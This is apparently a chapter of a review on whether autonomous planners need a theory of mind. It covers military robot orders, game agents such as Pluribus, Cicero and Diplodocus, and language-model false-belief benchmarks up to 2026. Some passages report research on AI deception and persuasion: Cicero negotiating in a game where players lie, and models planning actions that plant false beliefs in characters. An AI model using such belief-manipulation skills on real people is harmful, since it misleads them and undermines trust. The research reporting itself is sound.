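The best-known version of the claim came from outside the armed forces. In November 2016, Arend Hintze, then at Michigan State University, wrote an article for The Conversation, which is also available as Robohub's *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016). He was responding to a White House report that he thought paid too much attention to machine learning, "the boring kind of AI". To reach the sentient machines of popular imagination, he argued, researchers would have to cross the boundaries between four types:

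1. **Reactive machines** have no memories and do not use past experience. Hintze's main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It looks at the board as it stands and picks the best of the possible next moves. He put AlphaGo, Google's Go program, in the same class.
2. **Machines with limited memory** keep some information about the recent past. A self-driving car follows the speed and direction of other cars over time and adds this to its built-in knowledge of lanes and traffic lights. But it soon discards these observations, so it does not build up experience as a human driver does.
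3. **Machines with a theory of mind** would represent other agents as well as the world, and would understand that those agents have thoughts and emotions that affect their behaviour.
4. **Self-aware machines** would form representations of themselves. Hintze treated this as an extension of theory of mind and equated it with consciousness. He illustrated it with the difference between "I want that item" and "I know I want that item".

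His reason for the third type was that if AI systems are ever to "walk among us", they will have to understand that each of us has thoughts, feelings and expectations about how we will be treated, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. He added that working together is difficult, and perhaps impossible, without some understanding of one another's motives and knowledge.

This argument is about living and working with people, so it applies to the vehicle that brings supplies to frightened evacuees but hardly at all to a rover on an empty planet. Robohub's text doesn't argue that planning itself depends on theory of mind, and Hintze's own examples count against that idea. Deep Blue, at the lowest level, won at chess by planning, searching through its own possible moves and its opponent's replies.

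The order of Hintze's types is also doubtful. Remote Agent had a model of itself but none of any other mind, so it had part of the fourth type without the third. It did not need consciousness for this, and Hintze's fourth type treats two separate abilities, a self-model and experience, as one. He thought the third and fourth types were linked because we understand others through ourselves. For example, we assume that a driver honking behind us is angry because that is how we feel when we honk. Guarini and Bello made the same assumption, and it has the same weakness here.

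Many business articles and company explainers later repeated the four types, often as stages that AI must pass through in turn. Hintze's wording encouraged this, since he called the third type the "next, more advanced" class and the fourth the "final step of AI development". But the retellings usually left out his reasoning. Someone who reads only the list can easily conclude, without support from Hintze's article, that a machine must acquire a theory of mind and then self-awareness before it can do anything as advanced as running a mission alone.

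### What Air Force scientists asked for

*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) sets out what the US Air Force should want from its autonomous systems. Greg Zacharias was the service's chief scientist until 2018, but the book gives its authors' opinions, not official policy.

One of its examples is a February 2018 video by the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A dog-like robot with no arm comes to a closed door. A second robot, which has an arm, turns the handle and holds the door open for the first. Zacharias and colleagues thought that people off camera were almost certainly controlling both robots, but they used the scene to ask what the robots would need to do this without human control. The first robot would have to recognise that it could not turn the handle and that another robot could.

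They then imagined that the second robot's battery dies at the door. A planner whose goal is "go through this doorway" is stuck, but one that can replace this goal with "leave the room" may find another exit. The book uses the term metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, for the ability to notice that an approach is failing and change the approach or the goal. They believed that adaptive autonomous systems would need some form of metacognition, but thought the term "artificial consciousness" was probably "far too loaded" for what they meant.

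The example supports the weaker conclusion that metacognition is valuable when nobody has stated the goal at the right level, which is likely on a long mission. If a programmer had entered "leave the room" as the goal from the start and supplied a map of the doors, the robot would have found the other exit by ordinary search. The book reports no test comparing planners with and without metacognition. Zacharias and colleagues also cite a review which found that reasoning about one's own reasoning is intractable in the general case, so a practical system can do only a limited amount of it.

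Elsewhere, the book uses "self-awareness" much more plainly to mean that a system should understand its own health and its ability to complete a task. It argues that people will not trust, and so will probably not use, a system that lacks this. This is a good reason, and it concerns whether people will allow a system to operate. A drone is of little use to a pilot if it accepts a task without detecting that it is short of fuel. The book is less consistent about consciousness. It calls the term too loaded but later suggests that self-awareness requires "some sort of consciousness function", without explaining what this would do that a fuel gauge and a record of past performance could not.

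They also thought that a human and a machine on the same team each need a model of the other, and they expected any practical system to nest these models only one level deep. De Weerd and colleagues had found that a second level still helped in contests and bargaining, but the players' interests differ there, while teammates can tell each other what they know.

Zacharias and colleagues describe experiments by Mustafa Demir and others in which people worked with either human or machine teammates. In the all-human teams, offering information before anyone asked for it mattered more than answering requests. Teams that included a machine did less of both. To offer information at the right moment, a teammate has to anticipate what someone else needs to know. A rule such as "report the target's position whenever it changes" covers only the needs that its designers foresaw. The experiments are some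 of the better evidence that a theory of mind, or something with the same function, would improve a mission, but they concern missions that people and machines carry out together, not unsupervised ones.

Meanwhile, the Air Force's own research laboratory had a "playbook" system that never had to infer what the operator was trying to achieve, because the operator chose from a menu of tasks. An operator who wants a building watched selects that type of task and marks the place on a map. The software then picks a suitable vehicle, finds the shortest route that avoids forbidden airspace, and warns if the vehicle will be late. The operator can add anything the software does not know, such as poor visibility.

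### Orders that people and machines can both check

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California took this idea further. Don Brutzman and three colleagues published the theory in 2018. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the next stage, which was paid for by Raytheon, an arms manufacturer. Military units already deal with moral problems by giving trained people clear, lawful orders, and the group wanted to write orders for robots in the same way. They rejected the view that an ethical robot needs some kind of artificial morality.

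An order in their system is a short list of goals, each with instructions for what to do next. In a sample mission for an underwater vehicle, the steps are:

1. Search area A. If this succeeds, go to step 2; if it fails, go to step 3.
2. Take samples of the water in area A. If this succeeds, go to step 3; if it fails, go to step 5.
3. Search area B. Go to step 4 whatever happens.
4. Meet another vessel in area C. Go to step 5 whatever happens.
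5. Travel to the recovery point. If this succeeds, the mission is complete; if it fails, abort.

An officer can read this order and decide whether to approve it. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Brutzman (2020) proposed testing an order by asking whether the officer's own crew could carry it out. If the officer cannot understand the order well enough to judge this, it needs rewriting.

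Software then checks the order against a set of logical rules. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal. Under two other rules, a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can accomplish every goal and identify every constraint that applies. A vehicle that cannot recognise the edge of a forbidden zone should not receive an order that depends on staying out of it. Checking this requires information about the vehicle's abilities, which is a kind of self-model, but the people who prepare the mission can hold that information, and the vehicle itself may not have it. These were the two rules that the group's logical language could not express, so they had to be checked another way.

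The group wrote four test missions, each harder than the last. In the first, a vehicle finds and follows a sailor who has fallen overboard, working close enough to the ship for someone to take over the controls. In the second, it does the same for a lifeboat far beyond the horizon. In the third, it tracks and warns pirates who are attacking a merchant ship. It may attack them only after a human commander has confirmed who they are and ordered the attack.

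In the fourth mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to be transmitting a warship's radar signals. A swarm of robots that attacks as soon as it detects a threat would fire on the ship, which is a war crime. Under the group's rules, the robots must first compare the signal with everything else they know about the vessel, and they need human permission to use lethal force. That permission never comes, so they report the alert and start searching for whoever sent the signals.

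This is a false-belief problem, since the enemy wants the defenders to believe something untrue. The robots avoid the trap without representing the enemy's plan, because an explicit limit, "do not attack without confirmation", protects the hospital ship from this trick and from others nobody has thought of yet. The human who refuses permission may well need a theory of mind to suspect a trick, so the design moves that requirement from the machine to a person. The design is therefore not an example of a fully unsupervised lethal mission, and Brutzman and colleagues did not want one.

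They concluded that people can keep control of unmanned systems over long distances and periods, even when an enemy jams or deceives the systems. In 2020 their evidence consisted of mission designs and logical checks. The simulations were unfinished, and no vehicle had carried out the four missions at sea. The checks can show that an order is complete and consistent, but not that the vehicle will identify a pirate boat correctly.

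Explicit orders also leave gaps. In his notes on the pirate mission, Brutzman asks whether a vehicle that runs low on ammunition should fight to the finish or stand in reserve. Either answer is easy to write into the order if someone has thought of the question. If nobody has, and the radio link is down, the vehicle must follow a general rule, such as returning to its ship, or work out what its commander would have wanted.

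## Game-playing agents with and without models of people, 2017 to 2022

The arguments over armed robots produced very few measurements. Performance in games is much easier to measure because the rules and the goal are fixed, an agent can play thousands of times, and researchers can change its opponents or partners while keeping everything else the same. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built agents that beat top players without an explicit model of what anyone thinks, but agents trained in similar ways often did badly when they had to work with people.

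Most of these agents learned by self-play, which means that they improved by playing against or with copies of themselves.

### Strategies that work against any opponent

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind between two players has a value, *v*, that the first player can guarantee on average:

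> v = max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

Here *x* and *y* are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and *u* is the first player's average winnings. The first player finds the worst case for each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst case is best, without having to predict what the opponent will do.

The convoy that tossed a coin to choose between two equally good roads was using a strategy of this kind. Suppose instead that an ambush destroys four trucks on the northern road and two on the southern one, and that the ambusher can still cover only one road. If the convoy goes north with probability *p*, it loses an average of 4*p* trucks to an ambush in the north and 2(1 − *p*) to one in the south. These losses are equal when *p* is one third. The convoy then loses 1.33 trucks on average wherever the ambusher waits,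 so a model of his mind adds nothing to this strategy.

As with the coin toss, the convoy gives up the chance to exploit a predictable ambusher. If the ambusher waits in the south 80% of the time, a convoy that always goes north loses only 0.8 trucks on average, but it loses four if he predicts its route.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' safest strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Each player can work out an equilibrium separately, and the resulting strategies will still form one. With more players, they may not. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller picks one separately,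 they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

### Pluribus and AlphaStar

Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, played six-player poker, so it had no such guarantee. It started by playing at random against copies of itself. After each hand, it worked out how much better or worse the other available actions would have done and gradually chose the better ones more often. It used no records of human play. The main computation took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time.

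During a game, Pluribus refined this strategy by searching ahead. It assumed that each opponent might continue in any of four ways: with Pluribus's own self-play strategy, or with one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. It did not estimate which of these best described each opponent, and it never adapted to anyone's habits.

Pluribus accounted for what opponents could learn from its bets. If a player bets only with the best cards, the others soon learn to fold. Pluribus therefore calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balanced its bets across all of them, and only then acted on its actual cards. A human player might get the same result by thinking about what the others believe, but Pluribus did so without representing any particular person's beliefs.

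Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing Pluribus five at a time. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (forced opening bets) per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such players. Pluribus's win rate stayed fairly steady, even though the professionals had 12 days to look for weaknesses and each player kept the same alias throughout.

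AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, used more information about people. A one-on-one StarCraft match is a two-player zero-sum game, but players see only part of the map and have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so nobody can calculate an equilibrium. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method.

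AlphaStar then trained in a "league". Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The league kept old versions as opponents and added "exploiters", some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The exploiters found by trial and error what a human planner might look for by asking what a clever enemy would attack. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously online and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

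These results show that an agent can compete at a very high level without a built-in theory of mind, but they leave open what the network learned on its own. AlphaStar had a memory of the game so far, which it may have used to track something like an opponent's intentions.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the online games also did not test how AlphaStar would cope with an opponent who had time to study it. Before those games, in January 2019, the professional Grzegorz Komincz, who had lost five games to AlphaStar, beat a version with a more restricted view of the map. He kept threatening its base with a transport ship, and it kept pulling its army back. Brown and Sandholm note that, with experience, people learned to beat the StarCraft agents and similar ones for the game Dota 2. They suggest this was because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. A military opponent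 would also have time to look for such weaknesses.

### Cooking with a partner

Expecting perfect play is safe for an agent facing an opponent, because any mistake by the opponent helps the agent, but it is dangerous with a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a result of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 and gets 1 when its partner makes one.

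They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a round lasts 400 time steps. The five kitchens included a cramped one where the cooks easily collided and one where neither could make a soup alone.

The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a neural network on one set to imitate a human player, then trained an agent to cook alongside this imitation. They trained a second imitation on the other set and used it in place of a human partner in the tests. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a small group that practised together.

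The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves but far worse with the simulated human. They struggled to match the imitation's score with the same partner. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant against the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the group-trained one (*p* < 0.01). However, the researchers excluded 41 games from this analysis, many because people were not trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

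In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. It waited for its partner to bring soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would move in the same direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The human model that helped was a behaviour model that predicted the partner's next action from such things as the positions of the players, onions and pots. It did not model the partner's beliefs or learn during a game. The study is therefore good evidence that information about people helps an agent work with them, but not that the information has to be about their minds.

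An agent may not even need a model of human behaviour to work well with people. Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent might do well with people if it had trained in a wide enough range of situations. Fictitious Co-Play later put this into practice by training an agent with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in training, when they were still clumsy (*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, 2024). DJ Strouse and colleagues, who introduced the method in "Collaborating with Humans without Human Data" (2021), found that an agent trained this way scored higher with people in Overcooked than one trained with a human model, and that people preferred it as a partner.

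One reason is that the human models did not cover the full range of how people played, which *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found by comparing them with the original recordings. Errors in a model can also make a program play much worse. A planning program did well when Carroll and colleagues gave it the exact model of its simulated partner, but with the slightly different model made from the other recordings, it often got stuck in a loop and delivered little or no soup.

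Unlike these experiments, "On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI" (2019), by Rohan Choudhury and colleagues, compared a behaviour model with a theory of mind, using simulated driving. One robot car learned to predict a driver's actions directly, and another assumed that the driver was pursuing goals. The second needed less data and coped better when the situation changed, but the first did better once it had enough data. This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, and it supports the view that a theory of mind helps a machine with little experience of people, but not the view that it is a prerequisite.

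### Diplomacy and human conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players can rarely win without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they have to signal through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, then in the full game alongside SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games. In 2022, DORA played in a tournament with people.

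| DORA's opponents | DORA's average score | Score if all played equally well |
|---|---|---|
| One top human player, two-player version | 78%, after correction for luck | 50% |
| Six copies of SearchBot | 11% | 14.3% |
| Six people, 2022 tournament | 13% | 14.3% |
| Six copies of a DORA from a separate training run | 3% or 8%, depending on which run had the six copies | 14.3% |

A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply a weak player of the full game. The likely explanation is that a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies may have two equally good ways to attack a province, but they have to choose the same one. Copies of DORA had settled on shared habits during training, which differed from those of people and of the second DORA, even though the researchers had trained the second DORA by the same method.

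More self-play would not necessarily teach an agent to play well with agents outside its group. Each group's habits work well within that group, so self-play does not push the agent to change them. To change, the agent needs information from outside the group. When Bakhtin and colleagues started training from a network that had learned from human games, the resulting agent scored 36% against six SearchBots.

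In the two-player game, DORA beat top human players, but an agent trained only to beat DORA won about 86% of its games against the strongest version. Playing better than people is therefore much weaker than the guarantee von Neumann proved, which holds only for a strategy at equilibrium.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent called Diplodocus that kept human habits in view throughout its training. It scored each way of playing roughly as follows:

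> adjusted value = expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance is large when a strategy favours moves that people almost never make. The number λ (lambda) sets how much this distance counts. A player with a high λ sticks to the moves people usually make, while one with a low λ aims for the best result even if the move is unusual. Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of λ values but used a low one for itself. It could therefore predict human play without copying people's mistakes.

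In the 2022 tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six humans and one agent. Among the 43 humans and agents who completed at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly played at an expert level.

Diplodocus went a little beyond a behaviour model because it treated players as wanting to win as well as following habits. It did not need to represent false beliefs about the board, since everyone could see it. Players could mainly be wrong about what the others would do next.

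### Cicero

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between moves and often lie. Meta's Cicero was the first agent to play this version at a human level. The Meta team described it in "Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning" (2022). Cicero chose its moves and messages in four steps:

1. It predicted what each player would do, using the board, recent moves and its own conversation with that player.
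2. It revised these predictions with a method like that of Diplodocus, on the assumption that people act partly from habit and partly in their own interest.
3. It chose the moves that would do best against the revised predictions.
4. It gave a language model the moves it intended to make and those it wanted or expected from the other player, and the model wrote a message to match. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much.

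The second step protected Cicero from a simple trick by checking whether a move made sense for the players involved. In human games, players who have agreed to leave Paris usually do, so an agent that only imitated people might leave just because an enemy claimed to be glad that it had agreed to go.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the human players' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

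Cicero is the strongest case from these games that an agent benefits from representing what people intend. But it represented a player's intention only as the orders that player was likely to give that turn, and it did not model how a message might affect someone's trust in it later in the game. Cicero was also an excellent tactician, so the league results do not show how much its predictions from conversation contributed. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues investigated this in "More Victories, Less Cooperation" (2024), using about two dozen further games. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was limited in deception and persuasion, where understanding other people's beliefs should matter most.

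### Building a theory of mind directly

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt at DeepMind to train a network, ToMnet, to understand other agents. ToMnet had to predict the moves of simple agents searching a grid for coloured objects, without any information about how those agents made decisions. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, such as which object it preferred, and a second part summarised its behaviour so far in the current episode. A third part used both summaries to predict the agent's next moves.

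The false-belief test was a grid version of the chocolate story. An agent saw the blue object it wanted, but first had to reach a star elsewhere. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it noticed the swap only if the star was close to the blue object. ToMnet, which could see the whole grid, correctly predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would head back to the old location, and that one that had seen it would be much less likely to.

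ToMnet also avoided the shortcut that Fabricius found in young children, who expect anyone who cannot see an object to look in the wrong place. When the objects stayed where they were, out of the agent's sight, ToMnet still predicted that the agent would return to the right place. It was less accurate about the limits of an agent's vision, and overestimated how much distant changes affected the agent's behavior.

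It is less clear that ToMnet represented beliefs. A rule that agents return to where they last saw an object, unless something changes nearby, would give much the same predictions. A 2025 paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* tested a later version, ToMnet-N, and concluded that it succeeded mostly by recognising patterns from its training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. The original ToMnet did not depend on such examples, since Rabinowitz and colleagues got similar results when it had never seen a swap during training. But it may still have learned a general rule about behaviour rather than how to represent beliefs.

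ToMnet's more important limitation for planning is that it only observed other agents. It had no goal to pursue among them, so the experiment could not show whether its predictions would improve a plan. The researchers also decided what it should predict and when. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) argue in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that most AI systems with a theory of mind need this kind of cue before they use it. On an unsupervised mission, the system would have to recognize without a cue that someone's belief mattered.

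In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme that tried to put theory of mind to practical use. DARPA wanted software that could work out what the members of a human team knew and intended, and then advise them. Much of the testing took place in the video game Minecraft, where people searched damaged buildings for victims.

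In "Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment" (2021), Freeman and colleagues reported a test with 64 teams of three, whose members were given different information. Six programs and several human observers had to infer what each team member knew and predict both their actions and how well the team would do. The programs did better than chance, but the human observers were slightly better on some tasks and significantly better on others. In "Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks" (2021), Li and colleagues compared human observers' guesses with what players said they had been thinking, and found that even experienced observers struggled.

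In later ASIST experiments, the programs gave advice during the mission. Bendell and colleagues found in "Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind in artificial social intelligence" (2024) that AI advisers substantially improved the results of teams whose profiles suggested low potential. This does not show that theory of mind caused the improvement, because weak teams might benefit just as much from well-timed reminders that ignore what anyone believes.

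### From games to missions

Few missions are purely competitive, even in war. An ambusher may want to destroy a convoy, but he also wants to survive, and both sides may prefer that he withdraw without a fight. The convoy could then gain by letting him know it has seen him. A planner designed only for the worst case would never search for an outcome that benefits both sides, because it treats any gain for the ambusher as a loss for the convoy. A planner that represents what he wants is more likely to find one.

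A planner working among people who are not enemies needs some knowledge of their conventions. The kitchen and Diplomacy agents learned these from recorded games or from practice with varied partners. A vehicle bringing supplies to evacuees could similarly learn local driving habits from recordings of traffic, which are plentiful. Recordings of crowds at emergency deliveries are much rarer, and an engineer who wants to simulate such a crowd must first decide how its members will behave. If Choudhury's result carries over, a model of people's goals and beliefs would be most useful for dealing with these crowds.

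The games also had a fixed list of legal moves, and self-play can prepare an agent only for actions that its simulator contains. When an opponent made a bet of an unfamiliar size, Pluribus could round it to a nearby one or calculate a new response. Missions have no such list, so someone who wants to stop a supply vehicle can park a lorry across the road, send a false message or persuade a child to stand in front of the vehicle.

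The game agents also did not have to work out their own goal, because the rules defined a win. An instruction such as "get the supplies to the families", by contrast, does not specify which families should come first, so an agent that receives it may have to infer what the person who gave it meant. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) later set this task for language-model agents.

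Emotions played only a small part in these games. A Diplomacy player who has been betrayed may spend the rest of the game on revenge, even if it loses them points, and an agent can learn from old games how often this happens. But the players were sitting safely at computers, so the recorded games contain no examples of how people act in danger. Frightened evacuees, for instance, may run from a vehicle that has come to help them.

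## Language models infer mental states but do not always act on them, 2023 to 2026

The game-playing agents learned about people only from recorded moves, if at all. A language model learns to predict the next words in texts full of people who believe, want, fear and expect things. Predicting how a story continues often depends on what the characters know, though nobody builds a theory of mind into the model. Unlike the game-playing agents, a language model can also take instructions in ordinary words, so it is a more plausible basis for a general AI that carries out missions.

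### False-belief tests and small changes to them

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in 2023 that recent language models could pass false-belief tasks. In the version he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Each task included a false-belief story, three variants in which the character was not mistaken, and reversed copies of all four, and a model had to answer all eight correctly to get credit. A model using the shortcut that Fabricius found in young children would have failed this test.

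Within weeks of the first report, Tomer Ullman, who had worked on the inverse-planning models of 2009, showed that the result did not hold after changes to the stories that seem trivial to a person. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think it held chocolate. It made the same prediction when Sam could not read, and when she had filled the bag herself. Saad and colleagues report that, in a larger comparison, people also failed some altered false-belief tasks, so it is not entirely safe to assume, as Gurney and colleagues thought reasonable, that people would cope with such changes.

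In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave theory of mind tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and irony. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know something. But GPT-4 did well when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely instead of asking for a definite answer. It could make the inference, and had done worse only because it avoided committing to an answer.

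### Scores in 2026

*FANToM* (2023) noted that language models still scored below humans on various tests of theory of mind. Scores from Hendrycks and colleagues show that by 2025 GPT-5 had reached the human level of just over 85% on both FANToM and ToMBench.

Some newer models have scored lower. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine question sets. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72% on FANToM and 74% on ToMBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 62% and 70%. Neither was among the year's strongest models, but the answer format probably matters more. Each model had to return only an option's label, and under that rule GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored higher than both, with 78% and 75%. The study also used only part of each question set. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do with time to reason.

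*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max answered more than 80% of its questions correctly. Across 22 models, most results for emotions, desires and non-literal language fell between 80% and 95%, but median accuracy on questions about what another person perceives was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

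Language models have scored higher than the average person on tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who had taken the tests in earlier studies. These tests describe a situation in words and offer a few answers, whereas a driverless vehicle approaching a crowd would first have to work out the situation from its cameras.

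Most of Ullman's result also no longer holds for newer models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on his changes, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 Mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds of change with its reasoning switched on, and 70% with it switched off.

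All the models still failed almost completely on the other two kinds. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude identified this as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower was in the open, so Adu would see it when he came back into the room.

### What a pass shows

*ToMBench* (2024) uses the name "Clever Hans" for the suspicion that models pass theory-of-mind tests by relying on misleading cues. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people around him. Claude's answer about the flower looks like an example, because Claude matched the story to a familiar type and missed the detail that mattered.

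Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman argued in "Re-evaluating theory of mind evaluation in large language models" (2025) that much of the disagreement over whether these models have theory of mind arises because researchers don't state which question they are asking. Some ask whether a model behaves as people do, and others ask whether it reaches its answers by a similar computation. A test score that convinces the first group can fail to convince the second. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also pointed out that many tests measure other things along with theory of mind.

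The failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In another of de Haan's stories, a boy cleaning a kitchen has spilled flour everywhere when his father walks in and says how clean it is. Claude and Grok 3 Mini both considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet noticed the mess. They may have failed to picture the room rather than failed to understand sarcasm. De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and probably does not give them a new way of thinking about minds.

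Someone planning a mission needs to know whether the system behaves well among people, which a question-and-answer test measures only in part. They can mostly leave aside the question of computation.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave names to the two parts. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to answer questions about their mental states. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. In people, psychologists usually take it for granted that the two go together. Riemer and colleagues measured the functional kind by what an agent loses through failing to adapt:

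> regret = the sum over all rounds of (reward from the best play against this partner − reward the agent actually got)

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best play earned 1 point per round. The largest version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, it would have fallen short of the best play by 0.05 points per round. It actually fell short by 0.97, about what random play would give. A simple learning program that used no language fell short by 0.08.

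The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues found that a model can also play well without reliably predicting its opponent's moves. A small version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, had a regret of 0.07 against the same kind of opponent, but predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves when asked. It still did badly in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent's moves depended on the model's, with a regret of 0.91 compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

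A system's ToMBench score, good or poor, does not show whether it will use what it can infer or how well it will act. However, these models are now old, and the gap between inference and action looks different in later ones.

### From a belief to an action

To plan well around other people, a system must infer what they believe and then predict what they will do because of it. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues tested the prediction step separately. One story is about Mary, a shopper whose crisps are mouldy. The first question asks whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, the second whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and the third whether paying was reasonable. GPT-4o nearly always inferred that characters like Mary were unaware of the problem (95.6% correct), but it predicted their behaviour correctly only about half the time (49.5%) and usually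 judged that behaviour as if they had known (15.3% correct).

A checkpoint robot with this fault could infer that a driver had not seen the red light and still treat the driver as having deliberately ignored it. Some models newer than GPT-4o still have this weakness, at least when they answer with only a label. In tests by Chung and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% on a selection of two-option SimpleToM questions, no better than guessing, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67%.

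Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the false-belief test into a planning problem. Their models had to give characters certain beliefs by moving people and objects around. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could let him watch the clock go in, send him out of the room, and then take it out again. Harder goals concerned what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three goals. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a matching story with questions about it. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the results were:

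| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The three models in the middle could usually say what everyone in a story believed, but they failed at least half the time when they had to make the characters hold those beliefs. GPT-5 did not show this gap between inferring beliefs and bringing them about, and it achieved 74 of the 102 goals for which it had answered a question incorrectly. Only GPT-5 outperformed the forty people who did the same tasks by dragging figures around a screen.

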